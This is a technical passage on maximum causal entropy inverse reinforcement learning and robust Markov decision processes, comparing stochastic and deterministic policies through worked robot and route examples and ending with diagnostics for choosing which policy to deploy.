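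The flawless driver presses the same buttons at both slip rates, so the second set of demonstrations adds no information. More varied environments can help with a deterministic expert too, however. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh showing that a state-only reward can be identified up to its scale and a constant if the environments are suitably chosen.

If the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough. For a softmax driver in the corridor, one slip rate then determines the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues also give a way to test this assumption. With enough actions, most policies do not fit any state-only reward, so the equations may have no solution if the assumption is wrong.

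### What a wrong temperature does

In a single environment, a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, which leaves the planned actions unchanged.

The error is more serious when the learner combines two environments and the expert's temperature differs between them. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step, and the driver has a temperature of 1 when the wheels slip 10 per cent of the time but takes more care, with a temperature of 0.5, when they slip 30 per cent. In square 4, the causal entropy model predicts that the driver presses the wrong button 39 per cent of the time on the first floor and 28 per cent on the second.

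A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 on both floors can fit these frequencies perfectly, but the reward it recovers for square 4 is +0.8 for pressing WEST and −0.8 for pressing EAST, instead of −1 for both. It wrongly attributes extra care to a preference for pressing WEST. On a floor where the wheels go the wrong way 60 per cent of the time, EAST is the better button, but a robot with this reward keeps pressing WEST. More demonstrations on the first two floors would not correct the mistake.

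When the learner applies the softmax to a deterministic expert, the apparent difference in value between actions grows as the learner gets more data, even though the driver's preferences have not changed. After 100 correct presses out of 100, the learner can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 per cent, so the best action must be better by at least 3.5 times the temperature. After 1,000 correct presses out of 1,000, that minimum rises to 5.8 times the temperature.

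## Testing whether randomness makes the policy robust

No set of demonstrations covers every condition a machine will eventually meet. Some designers therefore choose a stochastic policy, hoping that a machine that varies its actions will not fail every time one plan fails. Whether this works depends on which conditions change and whether they change in response to the machine's policy.

### Robust against what

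The effects of actions may change, the sensors may err, the true reward may differ from the fitted one, or the machine may reach states that the demonstrations never included. A policy that withstands one of these problems can still fail under another.

As an example, the table compares two policies for the corridor robot with the overhead camera, its best deterministic rule and the softmax that fits the fallible driver. It shows the average number of steps each takes to reach the star, calculated for each fault.

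| Change | Deterministic rule | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 2.10 |
| Wheels slip 40 per cent of the time | 2.96 | 3.31 |
| Camera names a wrong square 10 per cent of the time | 1.70 | 2.22 |
| Camera always reports square 1 | 4.53 | 3.00 |
| Crossed motor wires, so moves go the wrong way 90 per cent of the time | 73.3 | 13.0 |

In the first three rows, the random presses only add to the errors that the wheels or the camera already cause. In the last two, the fault makes the deterministic rule wrong in the same way every time. With the camera stuck, a robot in square 4 keeps pressing EAST against the wall. With crossed wires, it drives away from the star. Random presses interrupt these repeated errors. Randomness would therefore appear to make the robot robust if a team tested only crossed wires, but not if it tested only a slippery floor.

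States missing from the demonstrations are a separate case. Suppose no demonstration includes square 4. On average, a robot that presses EAST there by default takes 10 steps to reach the star, and one that tosses a coin takes 2. But an IRL learner that has inferred a penalty per step can compute that WEST is best, taking 1.1 steps on average. The coin toss is harmless only because square 4 contains nothing dangerous.

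### Two routes and a blocker

A machine must choose between route A, which gives a reward of 1, and route B, which gives 0.9. Someone may block one of the routes, and the machine gets no reward if it picks the blocked one. The blocker knows the machine's policy but not the result of any random draw.

The blocker can reduce either deterministic policy to 0. If the machine takes A with probability x, it earns 0.9(1 − x) when the blocker closes A and x when the blocker closes B. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal:

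x = 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.474

This policy guarantees an average reward of 0.474, and it earns 0.947 when both routes are open. The protection therefore lowers the average reward by 0.053 per run in normal conditions. The policy does better on average than always taking A if the blocker acts in more than 10 per cent of runs.

The result is different if the obstacle is a fallen tree, equally likely to land on either route. Always taking A then earns more than the random policy, however often trees fall. Even if one falls before every run, always taking A earns 0.5 and the random policy earns 0.474. Randomness protects against someone who exploits the machine's predictability, but where a tree falls doesn't depend on the machine's policy.

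The gain also disappears if the machine can see the block before it chooses. Taking A unless A is closed then earns at least 0.9 and is the best possible response in every case. If the machine instead discovers the block only on arrival, and turning back reduces the reward by 0.2, trying B first guarantees 0.8. Trying A first with probability 0.25 guarantees 0.85, so randomness adds only 0.05. A sensor or a second attempt can therefore provide most of the protection.

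### When the worst case calls for randomness

A *robust MDP* extends this example to whole tasks. The designer specifies a set of possible transition models and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of ( min over T in the set of the expected return of π under T )

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use recorded transitions to build a confidence region, a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with, say, 95 per cent confidence. Their policy then performs at least as well as its calculated worst case with the same confidence. This method suits projects that have to estimate their transition model.

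Whether a policy needs randomness depends on how the uncertainties about different actions are related. Suppose each route now fails some of the time. In one version, either failure rate can be as high as 40 per cent, whatever the other is. In the other, the two rates add up to at most 40 per cent.

| Uncertainty | Always A, worst case | Always B, worst case | A with probability 0.474, worst case |
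|---|---|---|---|
| Independent across actions | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Tied together by a shared limit | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

When uncertainty is independent across actions, each action has its own worst-case value. A mixture can only average those values, so it can't do better than the best single action. Randomizing can help if the actions share a limit on how much conditions can worsen, because any worsening of A then leaves less for B. A deterministic policy exposes the machine to the whole limit on one route, while a mixture spreads the risk across both.

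*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) states that when uncertainty is independent across states and actions, some optimal policy is always deterministic and memoryless. If the uncertainty ties together the actions within each state but leaves the states independent, some optimal policy is still memoryless, but every optimal policy may have to randomise. The paper adds that these tied uncertainty sets are less pessimistic and typically lead to better policies, for example when the designer estimates the set from data. Its algorithms often solve these problems only slightly more slowly than ordinary MDPs.

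Tied uncertainty does not always require randomness. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) cites several results in which a deterministic policy remains optimal under extra conditions. For the camera robot, the same deterministic rule is best at every slip rate between 10 and 40 per cent, so it also has the best worst case over that range.

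If the slip rate can be anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, the best deterministic memoryless rule takes 14 steps in its worst case. Tossing a coin at every step takes 4 steps at any slip rate. No policy can guarantee fewer, because every policy takes 4 when the rate is 50 per cent.

A slip rate that applies everywhere also links the states. Ho and colleagues note that for general uncertainty sets that link states, the best policy may need both randomness and memory, and even calculating a given policy's worst case is NP-hard.

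### Memory and the range of possible worlds

Memory can help an agent more than randomness if the agent can learn which environment it is in. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. It does not know in advance which action leads to which state. The returns below are calculated from the example's formulas with a discount factor of 0.9.

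| Policy | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Same action every time | 0 |
| Coin toss every time | 2.37 |
| Fixed first action, then whichever action works | 3.84 |
| Coin toss once, then whichever action works | 4.29 |

The deterministic policy with memory beats the random one without it, and a single coin toss at the start adds a little more.

This advantage disappears if the set also includes every world in between. In one of those worlds, each action leads to the good state half the time, so there is nothing useful to learn and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that memory cannot improve the worst case when the states are independent and the set is *convex*, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

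Randomness can still be essential under these conditions. In another example, the agent earns nothing until it leaves its starting state. One action succeeds with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. Both deterministic memoryless policies guarantee only 0, while taking the first action with probability 0.73 guarantees 0.85.

A designer who adds intermediate worlds only for mathematical convenience may therefore underestimate the value of memory. If the robot's wires are either crossed or correct, the set of worlds should contain only those two cases.

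### What entropy regularisation guarantees

Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus to the return, as maximum causal entropy IRL does. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this bonus protects against certain changes. Their proof starts from a known reward, which an IRL project does not have.

Their result for changed rewards is easiest to follow for a single decision. Suppose two actions have rewards 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and an adversary may replace the reward r with any r̃ that satisfies

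log Σₐ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) ) ≤ ε

The adversary can lower one action's reward by almost ε, or lower both by smaller amounts. This is a shared limit, like the one on the two failure rates. For any policy, the worst average reward is then

(average of r) + (entropy of the policy) − ε

With ε = 1, always taking the better action guarantees a reward of 1.00, while the softmax policy, which takes that action 73 per cent of the time, guarantees 1.31. Under the original reward, the softmax policy earns 1.73, compared with 2 for always taking the better action. Eysenbach and Levine prove the corresponding result for whole runs, where the adversary's options also depend on which states the policy visits.

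This guarantee covers only limited errors in the reward. In the example, no action can lose more than ε. If a learner sets the penalty for opening the tiger's door at 1 when it is really 100, the error is 99, and an ε large enough to cover it would make the guarantee useless.

For changed dynamics, the guarantee requires training on a different reward. For runs of N steps, this is

r̄(s, a) = (1/N) · log r(s, a) + (entropy of the next state, given s and a)

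If J is the entropy-regularised return under r̄, the policy's ordinary return under r is at least N · exp(J) for every change in the permitted set. Because r̄ includes the logarithm of r, low rewards count heavily against a policy. The other term in r̄ favours actions with unpredictable results, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to make the policy harder to exploit. If every action is equally noisy, this term is constant and the designer can ignore it. Otherwise, the designer needs a model of the dynamics to calculate it.

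A more random policy gives the adversary a larger set of permitted changes. The limit applies to the average change over a run, so the adversary can alter a few transitions a lot or many transitions slightly. In an example with Gaussian noise, the adversary increases the noise and shifts every next state by b. This is permitted if ½b² plus a constant does not exceed the limit. Doubling the shift quadruples the ½b² term.

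The logarithm is a problem for IRL because it requires positive rewards, and the corridor's reward is −1 per step. In runs of fixed length, a designer could make the rewards positive by adding 2 or 10 to each one without changing the best policy, but there is no way to tell from the demonstrations which constant is right. Each constant gives a different r̄, which can lead to a different policy.

Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that their permitted set differs from those usually used in robust control, and that the method may not protect against those sets. They add that the designer still has to choose a temperature, and they find that only relatively high temperatures provide protection.

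### What their experiments changed

Most of their experiments compare soft actor-critic, which trains a stochastic policy using an entropy bonus, to TD3, which trains a deterministic one. In a simulated task, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal and was then tested with an obstacle that was absent during training. The deterministic policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the stochastic policy used many routes and often avoided it.

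In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst shift in the hole's position for each policy. Both policies succeeded almost every time with small shifts. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the policy trained with the entropy bonus succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. On benchmark tasks with altered masses, entropy-regularised training at a high temperature performed about as well as, or better than, two methods designed for robustness.

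Soft actor-critic and TD3 differ in more than randomness, so these comparisons don't isolate its effect. A cleaner experiment used one method at several temperatures and moved the puck after 20 steps. All the policies did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with large displacements.

A higher temperature exposes the robot to more varied situations during training and also makes the finished policy act more randomly. A robot that has practised from many puck positions might recover just as well if it always took its most likely action.

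Adding noise to a trained deterministic policy changes only how it acts. Eysenbach and Levine did this in a navigation task where some regions carried a large penalty. The noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also sent it into the penalized regions. The policy trained with an entropy bonus varied its actions little near those regions and more in the second half of the run, and it often avoided the obstacle. It could learn where to limit its variation because the reward marked the penalized regions, which a fitted reward may fail to do.

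### When the expert's environment differs from the machine's

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study robustness within IRL. The expert demonstrates in one environment and the learner acts in another. The learner has access to its own dynamics and to how often the expert visited each state, but not to the expert's dynamics. They prove a bound on the loss in return that this mismatch causes for maximum causal entropy IRL. The bound has the same form as the one given earlier for one-step errors in a transition model, with ε replaced by d, the largest difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities, summed over next states.

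In one of their examples, a mismatch between the expert's and the learner's environments makes the policy random for no good reason. The expert presses a button that leads to a state worth 1 per step, but 10 per cent of the time the button fails and leads to a state worth −1. In the learner's environment, this button always works, and a second button always leads to the bad state. To match how often the expert visits each state, the standard method has to press the second button 10 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 7.2 instead of the 9 it would earn by always pressing the first button.

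Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability at each step and chooses the worst action. If that probability is 10 per cent, the opponent's actions explain all the failures in the data. The learner can then match the expert's visits by always pressing the good button, and it earns the full 9 when the opponent is gone. In this example, the robust method produces a less random policy than the standard method does.

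An opponent of this kind gives no general reason to randomise. If α is the probability that the learner keeps control, the value of a state is

V(s) = r(s) + γ · [ α · (value after the learner's action) + (1 − α) · (value after the worst action) ]

Only the first term in the brackets depends on what the learner does, and a single best action maximises it. The learned policies are stochastic because the method includes an entropy bonus.

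The tests used five grid environments in which a move could send the agent to a random cell, with a probability of up to 20 per cent for the expert and up to 10 per cent for the learner. The standard method's return fell as the expert's environment became noisier. The robust method's return stayed closer to that of a planner given the true reward, although it was sometimes slightly lower than the standard method's when the expert's environment had little noise.

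The main comparisons use whichever of several opponent strengths performed best, and a designer would need the true reward to choose it this way. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the opponent's probability of taking control to half the estimated value of d, which requires a rough model of the expert's environment. Both methods produce stochastic policies, so the improvement comes from training against the opponent and is not evidence for adding randomness.

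### Random actions near hazards

To avoid a hazard, a deterministic policy only needs a reward that ranks the actions correctly. A softmax policy also needs the reward to show how much worse the dangerous action is.

Suppose a robot moves along a ledge for 20 steps, and at each step one action would send it over the edge, with a penalty of 100. The expert never fell, and the fitted difference between the safe and dangerous actions is only 3. A robot that always takes the better action stays on the ledge. At temperature 1, a softmax robot takes the dangerous action 4.7 per cent of the time and falls in 62 per cent of runs. Halving the temperature reduces this to 4.8 per cent of runs, which may still be far too many.

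This error is especially likely in IRL because experts rarely demonstrate disasters. If a task does call for randomness, the designer can limit the random choice to actions that someone has checked for safety.

Grand-Clément also raises a practical objection. In healthcare, where states are patients' conditions and actions are treatments, a random policy makes treatment depend partly on a random number generator. It can be difficult to explain to practitioners why two patients in the same condition received different treatments.

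### A perturbation test

A useful test holds the reward, sensors and memory fixed and needs only four policies to separate the effect of varied training from the effect of random action.

| | Takes its most likely action | Draws its action at random |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without an entropy bonus | Baseline | Adds random action |
| Trained with an entropy bonus | Adds varied training | Adds both |

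For the policy trained without a bonus, the designer can create the random version by applying a softmax to its action values.

1. Specify each change, its size, and whether it responds to the policy. Take the size from measurements where possible, such as the confidence interval for the slip rate. Test each change separately before combining them.
2. Search for the worst version of the change for each policy separately, as Eysenbach and Levine did with the peg. A change chosen to defeat the deterministic policy would give the random one an unfair advantage.
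3. For each version of the change, average the results over many random draws, and only then look for the worst version. In the two-route example, the worst single run of the random policy earns 0, which hides its guarantee of 0.474.
4. Measure completed tasks, time and damage directly, because the fitted reward may be wrong. Report accidents separately from the average result. Telling an accident rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes about 2,300 runs per policy, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.
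5. Repeat the test at several temperatures and with several training runs. Report what each policy loses when nothing changes, alongside what it gains when something does.
6. If random action helps, check whether a deterministic policy with a cheap extra sensor or a little more memory does as well.

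## Choosing and checking the policy to deploy

Maximum causal entropy IRL returns a reward and a stochastic policy that predicts the expert's actions under that reward. The designer can run this policy as it is, lower its temperature, always take its most probable action, or discard it and plan again with the learned reward and no entropy bonus.

### What each option preserves

Running the fitted policy unchanged preserves the expert's feature averages and, under the linear reward that Gleave and Toyer assume, the expert's return. This works only if the machine runs in the same environment with the same inputs as in the fit. The fitted policy also reproduces the expert's mistakes, so it matches the fallible driver's 2.10 steps per run.

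Lowering the temperature keeps the ranking of the actions in each state but makes the worse ones rarer. With the softmax based on Q\*, halving the driver's temperature reduces the average to 1.72 steps, but the feature averages then no longer match the expert's. Always taking the most probable action reduces the average to 1.56 steps.

Replanning keeps only the reward. Only this option lets the designer switch to a better transition model or to the machine's own sensors, since the other three need every input that the fitted policy uses. But it depends most on the reward being right, because the planner searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, even if it scores well only because of an error in the fit.

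There is a simple limit on what sampling costs. Suppose a softmax at temperature β chooses among A actions, and let d be how far an action's value falls below the best one. The average of d is β times (the policy's entropy − log Z), where Z is the sum of exp(−d/β) over the actions. The best action alone contributes 1 to Z, so log Z is at least zero, and the entropy is at most log A. Hence

average loss per decision ≤ β · log A

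*Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026) studies when to collect more evidence and when to stop. It uses this bound to give separate guarantees for policies that sample actions and policies that take the most probable action. The bound is loose. For two actions at temperature 1, it allows a loss of 0.69, while the largest possible loss is 0.28.

### The most probable action can be the wrong one

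If the behaviour model is a softmax over Q\*, always taking its most probable action gives an optimal policy for the fitted reward. Under maximum causal entropy, the most probable action may not be optimal for that reward, because the soft values include a bonus for randomness in later choices.

Suppose one action leads to a state with a single option, which pays 1. Another leads to a state with ten options, which all pay 0. The soft values of the two states are

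β log exp(1/β) = 1 and β log(10 · exp(0)) = β · 2.30

At temperature 1, the ten worthless options look better than the single good one, with a combined value of 2.30 against 1. At temperature 0.1, their value drops to 0.23. The good option looks better at any temperature below 0.43.

| Deployed policy | Chance of choosing the ten options | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted policy at temperature 1 | 79% | 0.21 |
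| Fitted probabilities sharpened to temperature 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 0.000002 |
| Soft values recomputed at temperature 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.9995 |
| Most probable action of the fitted policy | 100% | 0 |
| Reward solved again without the bonus | 0% | 1 |

"Lowering the temperature" can therefore refer to two procedures with opposite effects. Sharpening the finished probabilities strengthens the preference for the ten options, while rerunning the soft value recursion at a lower temperature removes it.

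The same thing happens in the corridor with the driver who always presses EAST. The causal model's penalty of 0.65 per step is too small to outweigh the entropy bonus, so its most probable action in every square is to avoid the star. A robot that always takes the most probable action needs 73 steps per run. Solving for the same reward without the bonus gives the best rule, which needs 1.56 steps per run.

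Planning again is the better choice only if the fitted model correctly explains the expert's behaviour. An expert who chooses the branch with ten options 79 per cent of the time may like variety, as the causal model assumes, or may value that state for itself. Under a softmax based on Q\*, the state is worth 1.30 more than the other, and the most probable action is the right one. The designer can test this by locking nine of the ten options. The expert should then choose that branch only 27 per cent of the time if the causal model is right, but still 79 per cent of the time if the expert values the state for itself.

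Duplicate actions cause a similar problem. If the designer lists the same button ten times, the entropy bonus treats it as ten different options. Merging actions with identical effects before fitting is safer.

### Small random errors add up

If a policy has a 2 per cent chance of taking a harmful action at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

For a 95 per cent chance of completing a run without an error, the probability of an error at each step must be about 0.05 per cent. This matters most when the harm is permanent. Where the machine can recover, as the corridor robot can after a wrong press, each error does limited harm, and the total harm grows in proportion to the number of steps.

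A softmax policy can choose a wrong action about 2 per cent of the time even when each wrong action is very unlikely. If one of 50 actions is right and the other 49 are each worth 8 less, each wrong action has a probability of about 0.03 per cent at temperature 1. Together they have a probability of 1.6 per cent, so only about one in five 100-step runs avoids them all.

A machine can also draw an action the first time it visits a state and repeat that action whenever it returns. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) does this, using a probability distribution over deterministic policies to express uncertainty about which one is optimal. If the machine faces the same state 100 times and each draw has a 2 per cent chance of selecting a harmful action, committing to the first draw leads to harm in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 87 per cent if it draws again on every visit. Committing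 makes no difference if the machine passes through 100 different states with independent draws. It can also bring back the risk of a memoryless machine getting stuck in a loop.

### Training with noise and deploying without it

Many reinforcement learning projects train a stochastic policy and deploy a deterministic one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as common in deep reinforcement learning and in the later stages of training language models.

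Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, analyse the practice for continuous actions. Their policy adds random noise of size σ to a deterministic action at every step during training, and the designer switches the noise off afterwards. If the action has d dimensions, they prove that

|return with noise − return without noise| ≤ L · √d · σ

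where L measures how strongly the return reacts to small changes in the actions. The policy that is best with noise, once the noise is off, can fall short of the best deterministic policy by at most twice this amount. They also construct a problem where the shortfall is at least 0.28 times L√dσ, so the bound has the right form.

Very little noise is therefore best for deployment, but it makes learning slow. In their guarantees with a fixed noise level, halving the permitted training error requires about 8 times as many runs, and the extra runs don't reduce the error from switching off the noise. Reaching the best deterministic policy requires shrinking the noise along with the permitted error, and halving that error then takes 32 times as many runs, or 128 times under weaker smoothness assumptions.

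Their experiments on three simulated movement tasks show the same trade-off. The difference between the noisy and noise-free returns grew with the noise, and the best deterministic policies came from intermediate noise levels. Among action-noise variances from 0.01 to 100, the best was 1 on a swimming task and 10 on the other two. They also tried perturbing the policy's parameters once per run. This worked better on the swimming task, which had longer runs and fewer parameters, and worse on the other two.

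A designer can also start with a lot of noise and reduce it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, prove that lowering the noise in planned phases leads to the best deterministic policy. Designers more commonly let the algorithm learn the noise level together with the policy. The guarantee for that practice needs fewer runs but covers only the best stochastic policy, so it doesn't directly cover performance once the noise is off. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026) applies gradual noise reduction to a finance problem and deploys the deterministic policy.

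Cost limits need a separate check when the noise is removed from a policy, because a policy that only just meets a limit with noise may break it without noise. The reverse can also happen. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound how much removing the noise changes an objective that combines the return with a weighted penalty for each limit, and this bound grows with the weights.

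All three analyses require the return to change smoothly with the actions. That is reasonable for a small change in motor torque, but not for a choice between a safe route and a shortcut, or between one option and ten.

### When switching off the randomness fails

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows how badly the switch can go with discrete actions. ProcGen is a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. Keshari trained 48 policies on eight of the games and ran each on unfamiliar levels, both by sampling its actions and by taking the most probable one. The table gives average scores for five games, both for these policies and for a player that presses buttons at random.

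| Game | Random play | Sampled | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, the same policies score five times as much as random play when they sample actions and about half as much when they don't. In Fruitbot, sampling is slightly worse. In Starpilot, where the policies were least random, the difference is within the noise.

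Keshari suggests that when a policy gives actions nearly equal probabilities, always choosing the most probable one can repeat a failing path that random play would eventually leave. Another possible cause is that a good behaviour's probability is split among several equivalent buttons, so none of them ranks first. To test this, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing. This never significantly improved on choosing the single most probable button and did worse in five games, which supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

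The policies came from short training runs, and most scored well below what standard training achieves, so the failures may be rarer in well-trained policies. In Heist, however, always taking the most probable action still scored below random play after about three times as many training steps, though other training settings also changed. By contrast, *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which deterministic policies typically did better in testing. Its method draws several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Those values include the entropy bonus, so in the example above this method would still favour the ten worthless options.

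These studies all trained policies on a known reward. They show that the designer has to measure what switching off the randomness does, but they don't show how large the effect is when the reward is inferred from demonstrations.

### Diagnostics

The checks below separate faults in the fit from faults in the deployed policy.

| Check | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of demonstrations kept out of the fit | Much lower than on the fitted runs | Too few demonstrations, or too flexible a reward |
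| | Lower than that of a simple table of action frequencies | A wrong behaviour model or transition model |
| Calibration of action probabilities | Actions given 2 per cent occur 10 per cent of the time | Systematic errors, a temperature that varies, or missing information |
| Return with and without sampling | Much better with sampling | Lookalike states, or actions too close to rank |
| | Much better without | The randomness only adds errors |
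| Loops under deterministic execution | The same observations and actions recur without progress | Hidden state, if the true states differ; otherwise a wrong reward or model |
| Gain from added memory | Better return in the machine's own runs | The smaller policy lacked useful information |
| | Better prediction of the expert only | The memory is copying information that only the expert had |
| Changed transition model | The deployed policy fails, but planning again works | The policy is too specific to the old dynamics |
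| | Planning again also fails | The reward has absorbed the old dynamics |

The first two checks test how well a model predicts the expert. Likelihood has to be judged against a reference point, because even a perfect model cannot predict random choices with certainty. In square 2 of the corridor, the correct softmax has an average log-likelihood of −0.39 per press, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that ignores the situation and always predicts the expert's overall frequencies is perfectly calibrated but of little use. The designer should hold out whole runs rather than single steps, since a hidden circumstance that lasts for a run would otherwise affect both the fitting data and the test data. The method for estimating missing observations can help locate any decisions where the deviations cluster.

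The other checks need real or simulated runs and a measure of success that doesn't come from the fitted reward. Keshari recommends including a player that acts at random, which takes minutes to run and would have exposed the failure in Miner. All the policies should start from the same conditions, because in one of Keshari's comparisons the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending only on which levels the generator drew.

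The designer should also check in the code how the program picks its actions. Keshari found eleven published ProcGen codebases that test on unfamiliar levels, and nine of them sampled actions without explicitly setting this in the code that runs the test.

A loop is easiest to recognise when the environment has no randomness, because a machine that returns to the same state with the same memory will then never leave the loop. In a noisy environment, the machine may escape by luck. The corridor robot that always presses EAST eventually gets out of square 4, but in 12 per cent of the runs that start there, it fails at least 20 times in a row. Logging the true state during simulation shows whether the robot is confusing two places, as in the maze where two cells with the same walls require opposite moves.

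When the transition model changes, the designer should refit the reward before planning again. In the earlier shortcut example, the learner's success rate of 0.95 and its inferred loss of 1 were both too low, and the two errors offset each other. If the designer corrects only the success rate, to 0.99, the shortcut seems to be worth 0.98, more than the safe route's 0.9. Its true value is 0.87, so correcting the success rate alone leads the designer to choose the worse route. The perturbation test in the previous section applies to changes that might occur after deployment.

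### Which policy to deploy

Prediction is the only use for which the fitted temperature should always be left unchanged. Suppose an expert takes one of two actions 70 per cent of the time. Predicting that action with a probability of 70 per cent gives an average log loss of 0.61. Halving the temperature raises the predicted probability to 84 per cent and the loss to 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. Predicting the most probable action with certainty makes the loss infinite the first time the expert does something else.

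| Case | Policy | Main check | Reason to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation, good transition model | Solve the reward again without the bonus and deploy the deterministic memoryless policy | Compare it with the fitted policy's most probable actions, and investigate any disagreement | A limit on expected costs, or an opponent who adapts |
| Full observation, poor transition model | Refit and plan across the plausible range of models, then deploy the deterministic policy with the best worst case | See which doubtful probabilities change the policy, and measure those first | Uncertainty that several actions share, which can make a mixture safer |
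| Partial observation, with memory | Plan with the machine's own sensors and deploy a deterministic policy that uses a belief or a finite memory | Look for loops, and test on runs where the machine chooses every action | Important states that still look alike with the memory available |
| Partial observation, without memory | Randomise only for ambiguous observations, with probabilities from planning and not from the expert's temperature | Compare the return with the best deterministic memoryless policy, and count harmful actions over whole runs | A hazard that a random action could trigger, or room for one bit of memory |
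| Prediction of the expert, with no policy deployed | Keep the fitted stochastic policy at its fitted temperature | Likelihood and calibration on runs kept out of the fit | A need for only the single most likely action |
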